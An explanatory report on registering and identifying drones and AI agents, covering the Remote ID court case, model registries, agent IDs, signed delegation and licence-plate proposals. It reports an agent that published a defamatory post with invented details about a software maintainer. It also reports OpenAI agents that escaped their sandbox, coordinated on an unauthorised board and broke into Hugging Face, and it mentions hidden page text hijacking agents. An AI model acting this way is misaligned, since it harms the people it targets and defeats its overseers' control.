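Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owned a drone shop, asked the appeals court in Washington to strike down the Remote ID rule. He accepted that identification was appropriate for genuine safety and security purposes, but objected that the rule would let the government track pilots constantly without a warrant, violating the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. He also pointed out that people may fly drones close to the ground in a fenced back garden, where American law strongly protects privacy.

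The court rejected the challenge in July 2022. Because Brennan wanted the whole rule struck down, he had to show that it would be unlawful in every situation. Pillard reasoned that people who fly drones outdoors can seldom expect a drone's location to be private, since others can see the drone. The rule does not apply indoors or inside netted enclosures.

She also distinguished Remote ID from the long-term tracking of phones and cars that the Supreme Court had restricted. The rule required drones to carry equipment but did not require police to monitor it. An FAA survey of more than 15,400 operators found that recreational pilots flew for an average of only about 94 minutes a month, so their signals revealed little about the rest of their lives. The FAA had also dropped a proposal for drones to report over the internet to companies that would store the data. Only the FAA could match a serial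 number to a name, and only for its own safety and security work.

That last restriction held for about a year. From September 2023, according to GAO, the FAA allowed itself to share owners' details with police and other agencies investigating violations of any law they enforce. The FAA published the change in advance, as the court had required, but pilots who had been reassured by the 2022 judgment now had less protection than it described.

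The signals have also proved fairly easy to collect in bulk. The FAA said it had no plans to store them, but anyone with a receiver can record what it picks up, and ASSURE's seven sensors gathered more than 4.2 million data points in about a year. In Indianapolis, about 31% of pilots' positions or take-off points were in areas mapped as low-density or medium-density residential. If a serial number repeatedly appears in the same back garden, an observer can identify the household without using the FAA's register. The court left pilots free to challenge particular uses of Remote ID data, and someone police had tracked this way for months would have a stronger case than Brennan did.

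## 2023 to early 2026: from registering AI models to identifying AI agents

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, urged governments to register the most advanced AI models. This early proposal would register designs, whereas drone regulators can register individual drones or the people who fly them. Over the next three years, researchers turned to identifying individual agents and recording what a person had allowed an agent to do.

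### A register of models

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former California Supreme Court judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly objected that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. They added that governments could not say who was building more powerful models or who would get to use them.

Under their proposal, a company whose model went slightly beyond GPT-4 would have to describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The company would keep the model and the data. The office would keep the descriptions confidential to protect trade secrets, whereas the European Union's draft AI Act provided for a public database. A company that gave deceptive or inadequate information would at least lose its registration.

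The proposal would also make it illegal to use an unregistered model, so a bank buying AI services would ask the supplier for evidence of registration. In her 2026 article, Hadfield compares this to an employer checking that a job applicant may work in the country. She suggests that software could check a model's status each time a customer's program calls it. The government could then quickly halt the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration, even if the developer was abroad.

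Hadfield and colleagues expected that most companies would comply and that those that tried to avoid registration would attract scrutiny. This reasoning works better for cars, because a police officer can see that a car has no number plate. A developer that trains an unregistered model on private computers does not have to show it to anyone. The duty on buyers would catch such a developer only if it tried to sell the model to businesses that obeyed the law.

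Hadfield and three co-authors developed the idea into a framework for policymakers in *AI Model Registries* (2024). According to Hadfield, China already had registers for algorithms and chatbots.

### Why a model's entry does not identify an agent

If the shopkeeper with forty disputed orders found out which model the agent used, a model register would lead only to the company that trained it. Thousands of other firms might have built agents on the same model, for millions of customers, so the shopkeeper still wouldn't know whose agent placed the orders. A type approval number would be similarly unhelpful to a witness to a car accident. If the agent used a smaller model, the register might not list the model at all, since the proposal covered only the most advanced ones.

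Hadfield separates the two kinds of register by who needs the information. Governments need to know about models to decide whether and how to regulate them, while courts need to know about agents. Someone with a claim must be able to name a defendant and deliver legal papers to an address, and a description of training data doesn't help with that.

### An ID for each instance

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed an identifier for each instance of an AI system, two years before a workshop drew up a number-plate design for agents. They treat an instance as roughly one user's chat session, so the identifier is closer to a number for each journey a car makes than to a number for the car. If the user asks the system to answer the same question again, the new answer starts a new instance, because the two versions of the conversation can develop separately.

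In the simplest version, the identifier has one part for the AI system and another for the instance. The company running the system would attach links to a description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

The paper uses scam phone calls as an example of how these links work. A user tells an agent to make the calls, and the agent starts several others to help. The phone company records each caller's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent. They then ask the companies running the agents for their logs, with a warrant if necessary, and use the logs to find the user.

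The ID does not have to contain the user's name, because the company running the agent can record which account the ID belongs to. DVLA keeps one register of cars, but each AI company would keep its own list, so the police would have to deal with many lists, as British police did before 1974. They would also depend on how carefully each company had checked its customers.

Chan and colleagues accept that the police could probably find the same user through internet addresses, so the ID might only save time. A scammer could also use a company that does not issue IDs, unless the phone company refused callers without one.

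An ID is useful only if the recipient can trust it. Digital signatures can show that someone has altered an ID or forged its author's name. It is harder to stop an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the equivalent of cloning a number plate. The paper suggests binding each ID cryptographically to the agent's outputs, so that an attacker cannot simply move it to another agent. The paper does not try to settle whether the ID's author deserves trust.

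It is less obvious why people would want their own agents to carry IDs, but the paper argues that others could insist on it. Governments could require banks to ask for IDs before large transfers, online services could limit how fast agents without IDs can use them, and large companies could refuse to deal with such agents. HTTPS, the protocol for secure connections to websites, became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. But websites gained visitors by adopting HTTPS, while agents that identify themselves currently lose access to some sites. Services will probably have to reward identification before many users choose it.

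Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use these services. This caution is sensible given the problems they list:

- People who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue an ID. An automated service could issue one, as Let's Encrypt does with certificates for websites, but it would not necessarily find out who the person is.
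- Someone can lend an ID, or use it to buy something for another person, as an adult might buy alcohol for a teenager.
- Companies could follow a long-running agent from site to site by its ID, as they follow people with cookies, and learn a great deal about its user.
- An innocent user could face accusations after an attacker copied an ID, much like the nurse who received penalties for a car with her number plate.

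### Linking an agent to a legal person

In their 2025 paper on infrastructure for agents, Chan and colleagues keep the idea of an agent ID but separate the question of who is responsible for the agent from the question of what others can safely assume about it.

Identity binding links an agent or its actions to the verified legal identity of a person or firm, to establish who is responsible. Many websites already require users to log in, but an account may lead only to a pseudonym, and two agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable system. The paper suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the real name and release it when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Linking every mouse click to a person might be impractical, so the paper raises the possibility of linking groups of actions instead.

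Platforms have their own reasons to want agents linked to their users. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which one person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. An agent could also be linked to someone other than its user, such as an insurer that has agreed to take some responsibility for the agent's actions.

Certification would address the other question. A certificate might state which tools an agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes sensitive information after use. Similar certificates for websites have worked poorly. TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. A 2009 study by Edelman, which the paper cites, found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because untrustworthy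 sites had more to gain from one.

Claims about an agent's future behaviour may also become outdated as it runs. A register entry that names a responsible firm is easier to keep accurate, because checking it does not require predicting what the agent will do. This is a good reason to keep certification separate from the register, so that a weak certificate does not discredit the register.

Identity binding can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Somebody has to collect their details, which attackers could steal, and losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers or put people in danger. Chan and colleagues conclude that identity binding may not be appropriate for every use of agents.

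### How a signed delegation works

Even if an airline knows whose agent it is dealing with, it does not know what that person has allowed the agent to buy. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the person to sign a limited permission that the airline can check. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two protocols people already use to sign in to one website with an account from another, or to let a calendar application read their flight bookings.

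The design uses three *tokens*, which are small digitally signed files. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records the delegation. The table applies them to the customer who wants a return flight to Lisbon for under £300. She gives the agent permission on Monday, set to expire on Friday, but changes her mind on Wednesday.

| Step | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
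| The customer signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a user token | Someone with access to her account signed in | Her legal name, if the provider checked only an email address |
| She registers the agent with the provider, which issues an agent token | The provider has a record of this agent | That the agent works as described |
| She signs a delegation token for one return ticket to Lisbon, under £300, from approved websites, until Friday | Someone with her signing key approved these limits | That she understood them |
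| The agent sends the tokens to an airline's website with a request for a £280 ticket | The sender has the tokens | That the sender is her agent, unless it also proves that it holds the agent's secret key |
| The website checks the signatures, limits and expiry date, and whether she has cancelled | The purchase is within a permission that still stands | That this is the flight she wanted |
| She cancels the permission on Wednesday | Websites that check after this should refuse the agent | That the agent has stopped running, or has bought nothing already |

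The delegation token contains a *hash* of each of the other two tokens, a short code calculated from that token's contents. If someone replaces the agent token with another, the hash no longer matches. The website can therefore tell that the customer gave this permission to this registered agent.

The website can refuse to sell a £340 ticket even if the agent has completely misunderstood the customer. But if the customer left dates out of the permission, the website may sell a ticket for the wrong month. Hidden text on a web page might trick the agent into choosing a terrible flight for £299, and the purchase would pass every check. The permission limits the damage a confused or hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't improve the agent's decisions.

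South and colleagues argue that the limits on an AI agent should be precise rules that ordinary software can enforce. A language model may misread an instruction such as "don't touch my private emails", or an attacker may get it to ignore one. Most people will not want to write such rules, so the paper suggests having a model draft them from plain instructions for the person to approve. But the person may miss a mistake in the draft, and people who receive too many approval requests tend to grant them without reading.

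A limit on the number of tickets is harder to enforce than a limit on the price. If the agent sends the same tokens to two airlines at once, each sees a valid permission for one £280 ticket, and the customer may end up with two. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes that a service reserve part of the customer's allowance before each purchase and then issue a single-use credential. The seller then relies on both signatures and a record that is correct at the moment of sale.

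Cancelling a permission also depends on a current record. The delegation token can include a web address where sites check whether the permission still stands. An airline that checked on Tuesday and saved the answer may still sell a ticket on Thursday, after the permission has been cancelled. The expiry date limits this risk, because the permission ends on Friday whether or not anyone checks.

The design reduces privacy because an identity provider that handles every sign-in can see which services a person's agents use. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, *verifiable credentials*, which are signed statements that people hold themselves and can show in part. These reveal less to a central company, but developers would have to rebuild features that the older protocols already have, such as cancellation.

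The signed permission could also be useful in court. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be bound by what someone else did on their behalf if an outsider reasonably believed that the person had allowed it. How courts will apply this to AI agents is uncertain, although a Canadian tribunal has held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. With a signed permission, an airline could show that a customer had approved a £280 purchase, and the customer could show that she had not approved one for £340. A British hire firm similarly relies on a statement that the driver signed before taking the car. Like that statement, the signed permission records who was using the agent and on what terms, which a register entry naming the agent's keeper would not.

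### What is in use in late 2026

These papers did not lead to a public register of agents comparable to DVLA's, but companies have begun to use some of the techniques. Signed web requests are among the most developed. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a common format for them. Meunier (Cloudflare) and Major (Google) set out the format in a 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

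The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key and includes the address, so a website can fetch the public key and check the signature. Cloudflare already verifies these signatures in its firewall and bot-management products, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. The post also gives 30 April 2026 as the IETF group's deadline for submitting its standards for approval, but the text was still a draft in September.

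A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with a key published at that address. Meunier and Major say it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Delegation is outside the draft's scope. The system is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, so it does not stop an agent from abandoning its address and starting again with another.

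The minimum signature covers the website's name and the agent's address but not the contents of an order. Anyone who intercepted the signature could reuse it on the same site until it expired, and the draft recommends an expiry within 24 hours. Providers can choose to sign more of the request. If the agent in the shopkeeper's log had signed its forty orders, the shopkeeper could have blocked its address and perhaps complained to the provider, but would still not have known the customer's name.

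A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), describes a card on which an agent's operator can give a name, contact details, a purpose and the expected number of requests. Operators must fill in at least one field but can choose which, whereas the keeper of a British car must give a name and address. The draft's "registry" is a list of web addresses where these cards can be found, and anyone could publish such a list on a public file server. A registry may alert websites when it removes an agent.

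Payment companies have gone further towards recording permission. *Provable Authority* describes Google's payment protocol, in which the user authorises a transaction through a signed mandate tied to its contents. A basic signed web request doesn't include this. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have a standard for checkout by agents, and a Visa protocol lets merchants authenticate agents. These systems help with purchases but not with an agent that sends abusive emails or breaks into a computer.

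Some companies also keep internal directories of agents. In 2025, Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which lists a company's agents in the same directory as its employees' accounts. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every agent in a company should have a permanent identifier and a named human owner who is accountable for it. An outsider could not look up the owner, but the company could name them when asked, as an engineering firm that records who drives its cars can name the driver. In February 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents.

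### Registration, courts and revocation

Hadfield argues that markets for agents need public registration because a private register can set rules for its members and the parties to a transaction, but cannot bind an outsider whom an agent harms. She models her proposal on company registration. A business must give the state an address and name someone to receive legal papers, so a customer can sue it without tracking down its shareholders. A customer could likewise use an agent's entry to find out whom to sue.

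Legislatures would still have to decide who is liable. They could hold either the user or the developer of the underlying model liable for everything the agent does. Hadfield also thinks the law may eventually treat agents as legal persons that can own property and be sued, in which case they would need assets or insurance to pay claims. Any of these rules would require registration, and a government could start it before choosing among them. But as vehicle registers have shown, an entry is of little use to a claimant if the person named has no money or the address is false.

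In Hadfield's view, revoking an agent's registration would end the agent's economic value without anyone having to find or switch off the software, because anyone dealing with it would have to check its registration first.

This claim is convincing for an agent that trades openly. Hadfield takes an example from Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who imagined telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would need suppliers, a warehouse, delivery firms and customers. If suppliers had to refuse it once its registration was revoked, its business would soon stop. The checks would have to be automatic, since a small shop could not look up every agent by hand. The authority would also need a quick way to correct mistakes, because a wrongful revocation could ruin an honest business just as fast.

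Revocation is weaker against fraud. The victim of a scam call does not know that an agent is calling and so will not check its registration. The phone company or the bank that receives the money might check, so they are better places to enforce the rule. The scammer could then register a copy of the agent under another name. To prevent this, the authority would have to bar the person as well as the agent, and check identities well enough to recognise that person again.

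Some agents harm parties that never agreed to deal with them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their restricted environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute. A duty to check the agents' registration would not have helped Hugging Face, because there was no transaction for it to refuse. It had to rely on its own security and on OpenAI's ability to contain the agents.

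Revocation could still affect the company behind such agents. OpenAI has many lawful customers, so it would have a strong reason to prevent break-ins if an authority could suspend the registration of its commercial agents after one. The authority would first have to find out what had happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report another incident, involving the software library service RubyGems in May 2026, and that this may be partly because of uncertainty about what the European law requires.

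## January to August 2026: agents that were hard to trace, and a number-plate design for them

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular piece of software, publicly asked who was running an AI agent that had attacked him online. The operator replied about six days after the attack but did not give a name. That year, researchers also counted the people behind a social network for agents, and a company did not know for days whose agents had broken into its systems. By August a workshop had drawn up an identification scheme for agents that its designers compare to a license plate.

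### An attack on a software maintainer

Shambaugh maintains matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small code change on GitHub, where the project's volunteers work. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It had searched the internet for personal information about him, and it presented invented details as fact.

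The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who linked to Shambaugh's account on 12 February, noticed signs that the agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers. Those signs did not reveal who owned the agent. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that whoever deployed such an agent was responsible for it in theory, but that finding out whose computer it ran on was "impossible". People can install OpenClaw without giving a name, and no company can switch off the copies already installed.

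Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. He also asked for forensic help, and Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The data showed that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the software was acting on its own, but it did not identify the owner. He told anyone claiming to own the agent to post a unique code from one of its accounts to show that they controlled it.

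The operator came forward in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They described the agent as a "social experiment" in scientific programming and ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. They switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

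Shambaugh could not verify any of this. He gave a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He had found some clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

A voluntary register would probably not have helped, because someone who wants to stay anonymous has no reason to join. But if GitHub had refused unregistered agents, this operator might well have registered, since by their own account they wanted the agent to fix bugs and did not expect it to attack anyone. The agent posted its blog, comments and code through GitHub, so one company could have enforced the rule. Shambaugh could then have asked for the operator to be contacted on the first day, instead of waiting while the agent kept running.

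He contrasted his experience with what happened when a reporter at the news site Ars Technica used AI to produce quotations that Shambaugh never said. The site admitted the mistake, the reporter apologised, and readers knew whom to blame. Shambaugh called for policies on identifying agents, tracing their owners and making operators liable, which platforms would have to enforce.

### Eighty-eight agents for every owner

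Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz warned its maintainer that anyone could read and change the site's database. The maintainer fixed the last flaw about three hours later. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only 17,000 human owners, about 88 per owner, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

The ratio is an average, and a few people may have registered most of the agents. Moltbook set no limit on how fast someone could register them, so a short program could have added millions. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so people could pose as agents and post. The number of registered agents is therefore weak evidence of how many agents existed or were active.

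Wiz was looking for security flaws and found the database within minutes of browsing the site. The database worked partly as a register, since it linked agents to their owners and held the owners' email addresses and X account names. But according to Shambaugh, Moltbook asked owners only for an unverified X account. Someone harmed by an agent could have followed the link to an invented person.

Even a correct entry could have led to the wrong owner. The database exposed the secret tokens agents used to prove their identity, so anyone who copied one could post as that agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the result as large-scale impersonation. The owner of an impersonated agent would have been in the same position as the nurse whose number plate somebody cloned.

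An official register that checked names would have shown how few people had the 1.5 million agents. It would have worked better with one number per owner, as for recreational drone flyers in the United States, than with a new entry for each agent that a program created. It would also have needed better security than Moltbook, which exposed email addresses that its users expected to stay private. A national register of agents would be a much more attractive target for attackers.

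### Five days to name OpenAI

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. At first neither company knew that OpenAI was responsible. The dates below come from the two companies' own accounts.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
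| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches |
| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

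Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study. It could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not who was running it or which model it used, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company. When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, it wrote as a possible victim.

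The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own computers, and staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI published a statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

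That was eight days after the break-in ended and five days after Hugging Face announced it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

An outside investigation in August showed how many agents were involved. Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Brief independent investigation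 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered events up to 13 July, so the account of how the companies traced the agents a week later rests on what the companies themselves have published.

A register of agents would probably not have sped this up much. OpenAI meant to keep these agents off the internet, so it would have had little reason to give them public identifiers, and agents using other people's credentials would have been unlikely to show their own identifiers. A list of contacts for each server might have helped once Hugging Face noticed the OpenAI name. All 700 agents were OpenAI's, so one entry for the company would have been as useful to Hugging Face as 700 separate ones.

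The companies found the answer because both had kept detailed records and OpenAI was willing to share its findings with the victim, which a criminal group would not have done.

### What agents tell websites

Suppliers of ordinary agents have commercial reasons to identify them or not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by 31 December 2025. The agents were selected from 95 candidates. Each had to be general-purpose, usable without software engineering skills, and either the subject of substantial public interest or the product of a large or prominent developer. The 30 agents were 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

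Seven of the researchers collected 45 items of information about each agent from documents, websites and demonstrations. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the results, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is AI | 21 |
| Developer publishes a stable browser label and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
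| Agent uses a label like that of the Chrome browser and a home or local network address | 6 |
| Agent signs its web requests | 1 |

The researchers did not test how the agents behaved. Some of the 21 agents may disclose that they are AI without their developers having documented it, and an agent whose developer promises disclosure may not provide it. The sample also ends before OpenClaw became widely known and leaves out small and specialised agents. The study is better evidence of what large developers tell the public than of how often websites can recognise an agent.

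The business platforms generally leave it to their customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Browser Use, one of the agents that Wang and colleagues detected, advertises that it browses "like a human". OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests.

Perplexity, an AI search company, argues that an assistant fetching a page for someone works "just like a human assistant" and may ignore a website's instructions to automated visitors. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has a point, since people do not expect a personal assistant to wear a badge in a shop. But a shop can ask a human assistant who sent them, and can sue or report them if they lie, while a website has no one to ask about an unlabelled agent.

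Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Their figures support this for disclosure, but a rule requiring agents to say they are AI would still not give a shopkeeper the customer's name.

### The workshop's license plate

Twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, industry, standards bodies and regulators met on 8 and 9 August 2026 to discuss what societies need to live with large numbers of agents. Gillian Hadfield hosted the workshop with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. She described the workshop's proposals later that month with the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, and a colleague, Leo Wu.

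Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that Hugging Face eventually learned who was responsible, but that a malicious operator could cover its tracks. They also worry about agents that run on poorly monitored computers with no human principal at all. Their design has four parts:

- **A pseudonymous identifier.** The agent carries an identifier that leads to a responsible legal person without revealing who that person is. It is "pairwise", which means that the agent uses a different identifier with each party it deals with.
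- **A third-party registry.** The principal registers the agent with an organisation that is neither the principal nor the other party to the transaction. The registry keeps the link between the identifier and the person.
- **An agent profile.** The registry can also hold information about the agent, such as its provider, the model it runs on, the tests it has undergone, what it may do and who approved this. The other party can ask for some of this or ignore it.
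- **Disclosure through legal process.** A neutral organisation can hold the sensitive records in escrow and release them, in whole or in part, under due process of law if the agent causes harm.

An agent's identifier is like a license plate in that a stranger can learn little from either without the registry. But a car shows the same plate to everyone, while an agent would show each shop a different identifier, so shops could not track a customer's agent across the internet by comparing identifiers. This addresses a concern that Chan and colleagues raised about earlier agent IDs.

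The same feature makes fraud harder to notice. If an agent placed forty bad orders at one shop, the shopkeeper would see them all under one identifier and could block it. If it placed one bad order at each of forty shops, each shopkeeper would see a different identifier and might assume the loss was bad luck. Only the registry could tell that the forty identifiers belonged to one agent, so it would have to collect the complaints, but the workshop's design does not assign that job to anyone.

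### One purchase under the design

Suppose the owner of a design studio wants an agent to buy £2,400 of software licences from a reseller, which delivers them by email.

1. The owner registers the agent. The registry checks her identity and records her as the principal. She adds a profile showing the agent's provider and model, and a limit of £2,500 on software purchases that month.
2. The agent receives an identifier to use with this reseller. When it asks a second reseller for a price, it uses another.
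3. The agent places the order. The reseller might ignore the identifier for a £10 purchase, but this time it asks the registry whether the identifier is valid and whether the limit covers the price. The registry confirms both without giving the owner's name. A signed delegation could prove the limit too.
4. The reseller sends the licences. A month later the card company takes back the £2,400, because the card belonged to someone who had never heard of the studio.
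5. The reseller asks a court to order disclosure. The registry, or whoever holds its records in escrow, provides the owner's name and address, and the reseller can make a claim against her.

She might then reply that a thief had copied her agent's credentials, or that an employee had given the agent the card number. A British keeper must tell the police who was driving, but the workshop's design does not require a principal to say who instructed the agent. The reseller would have a person to sue but might still have trouble proving what happened.

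Going to court makes sense over £2,400 but not over a £30 order. British parking companies can get a keeper's address without asking a judge. Hadfield and her co-authors write that shops and outsiders could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", but they would release the most sensitive data only through legal process. A registry would need a cheaper procedure for small claims, such as forwarding a complaint to the principal and disclosing the name only if nobody replied.

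The article also requires an agent's ID to work whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and even if someone copies the agent or merges it with another. It doesn't explain how the registry would achieve this goal.

One reader of AI Frontiers, the magazine that published the proposal, objected that the scheme assumes agents will show their credentials, which a hijacked or badly behaved agent may not do. This objection applies to the Hugging Face break-in but matters less where a shop can refuse an agent with no identifier. Another reader noted that European law already treats a business as the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. That rule determines which business has a provider's duties, but it does not help someone who cannot identify that business, and it does not cover most shopping agents.

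### Whether registration needs a law

Hadfield and colleagues write that their proposal needs no new legislation or government body. Companies could begin with existing technical standards for proving facts about an agent, limiting its authority and recording its actions. Earlier in 2026, however, Hadfield had argued that registration should be public because a private register cannot bind outsiders.

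The two positions are compatible if the private registries are only a start, and they could be a good start for purchases. The studio owner agrees to the registry's terms when she registers, and the reseller agrees to them when it checks her identifier. If she breaks the terms, the registry can withdraw her identifier. Large shops and payment companies could make registration a condition of doing business, much as card companies already set terms for merchants.

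Existing law could also handle part of the disclosure. An English court can order a business that has become mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer, and American claimants can sue an unknown defendant and then demand records that would reveal the name. Either procedure could work with a private registry, but only if the registry had checked the name.

Shambaugh's case is harder for a private scheme. He had not bought anything from the agent or agreed to any registry's terms, and the operator could have used a registry that checked nothing, or no registry. A private registry cannot fine an operator who stays outside it, and a competing registry may attract customers by checking less. Britain's parking companies can pursue a keeper who never signed anything because Parliament gave them that right in 2012.

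The article's examples also suggest a need for legislation. It notes that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and suggests that agents might have to provide more identification before they open accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. Banks check identity largely because the law requires it. A company that rents out chips would lose business if it asked for identification and its competitors did not.

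So the claim that no new law is needed holds for a scheme that honest firms join to trade with one another. But a scheme meant to protect strangers needs a legal duty to register, a penalty for false details and a requirement that at least some businesses turn away unregistered agents. A government could impose all three and still let private organisations keep the lists, provided it set minimum standards for checking names.

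### A domain name for an agent

Esther Dyson supports a model between a private club and a government register. She was the founding chair of ICANN, the international body that oversees internet domain names, from 1998 to 2000. She now advises the Agent Community Foundation, which wants to run a new set of domain names ending in ".agent", and she discloses that interest in her article.

Under this model, the owner of an agent that deals with the public would apply for a .agent name, as a business applies for a website address. The foundation would check the owner's identity and set rules on transparency and liability, backed by ICANN's contracts and technical system. The proposal compares .agent to .edu, which only educational institutions can use. Dyson also wants every owner to carry liability insurance, because she would trust an insurer with money at risk more than a marketing firm's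 assurances. An insurer could also pay a victim when the owner cannot.

Dyson acknowledges that ICANN leaves most decisions about who may hold a name to each registry, and that anyone who pays can have a .org address, although many people assume the ending is for nonprofits. A .agent name would therefore be only as reliable as the foundation's checks.

The foundation planned to apply through a route for community organisations, which lets a successful applicant avoid an auction. Applications were due on 12 August 2026, and Dyson hoped for a decision in 2027. Applying would cost at least $500,000, including legal fees. Hugging Face, Oracle and Alibaba Cloud were among the foundation's supporters, but OpenAI and the other best-known AI companies had not signed up. If the name goes to auction, a company that sells AI tools could win it and set looser rules, or rules that favour its own customers.

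A domain name identifies an agent's public address more readily than the particular copy that placed an order, so a shop would still need signed requests to link that copy to the address. Owners who disliked the insurance requirement could use a different domain ending or no domain name at all. The model suits a travel company that wants customers to trust its booking agent, but it would have given the operator of MJ Rathbun no reason to sign up.

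## 2026: who would hold an agent's registration, and what happens when the agent is sold or copied

A kitchenware shop in Bristol rents an AI agent that finds suppliers and orders stock. A software company built the agent on an AI laboratory's model and rents it to 2,000 shops. The owner asks for 300 mugs printed with the shop's logo, but the agent orders 3,000, for £9,000. Nobody else will buy the mugs, the shop cannot pay for them, and the printing firm has only the agent's ID. A register could link that ID to a name, but the law would first have to settle whose name to register.

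### Four possible holders

The shop is both the agent's principal, because the agent buys on the shop's behalf, and its deployer, because the shop put it to work. But if a buying group set up the agent for thirty member shops, the group would be the deployer and each shop a principal.

| Possible holder | Control | Benefit | Power to stop the agent | Can the printing firm find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
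| Shop (principal) | Sets tasks and budget | Gets the stock | Can cancel its own rental | Only if someone has recorded its name |
| Buying group (deployer, if separate) | Chooses the agent and its settings | Members' fees | Can withdraw it from all thirty shops | More easily than a single shop |
| Software company (provider) | Writes and updates the software | Rent from 2,000 shops | Can stop it for one shop or all | Yes, if the ID shows the provider |
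| Laboratory (model developer) | Trains the model | Fees for using the model | Can cut off the software company | Yes, if the ID shows the model |

The shop's owner chose the task, and the stock was for her. Control and benefit, which the German test uses to identify a car's keeper, therefore both suggest that the shop is the agent's keeper. The owner may also be the only person who can say whether she asked for 300 mugs or 3,000.

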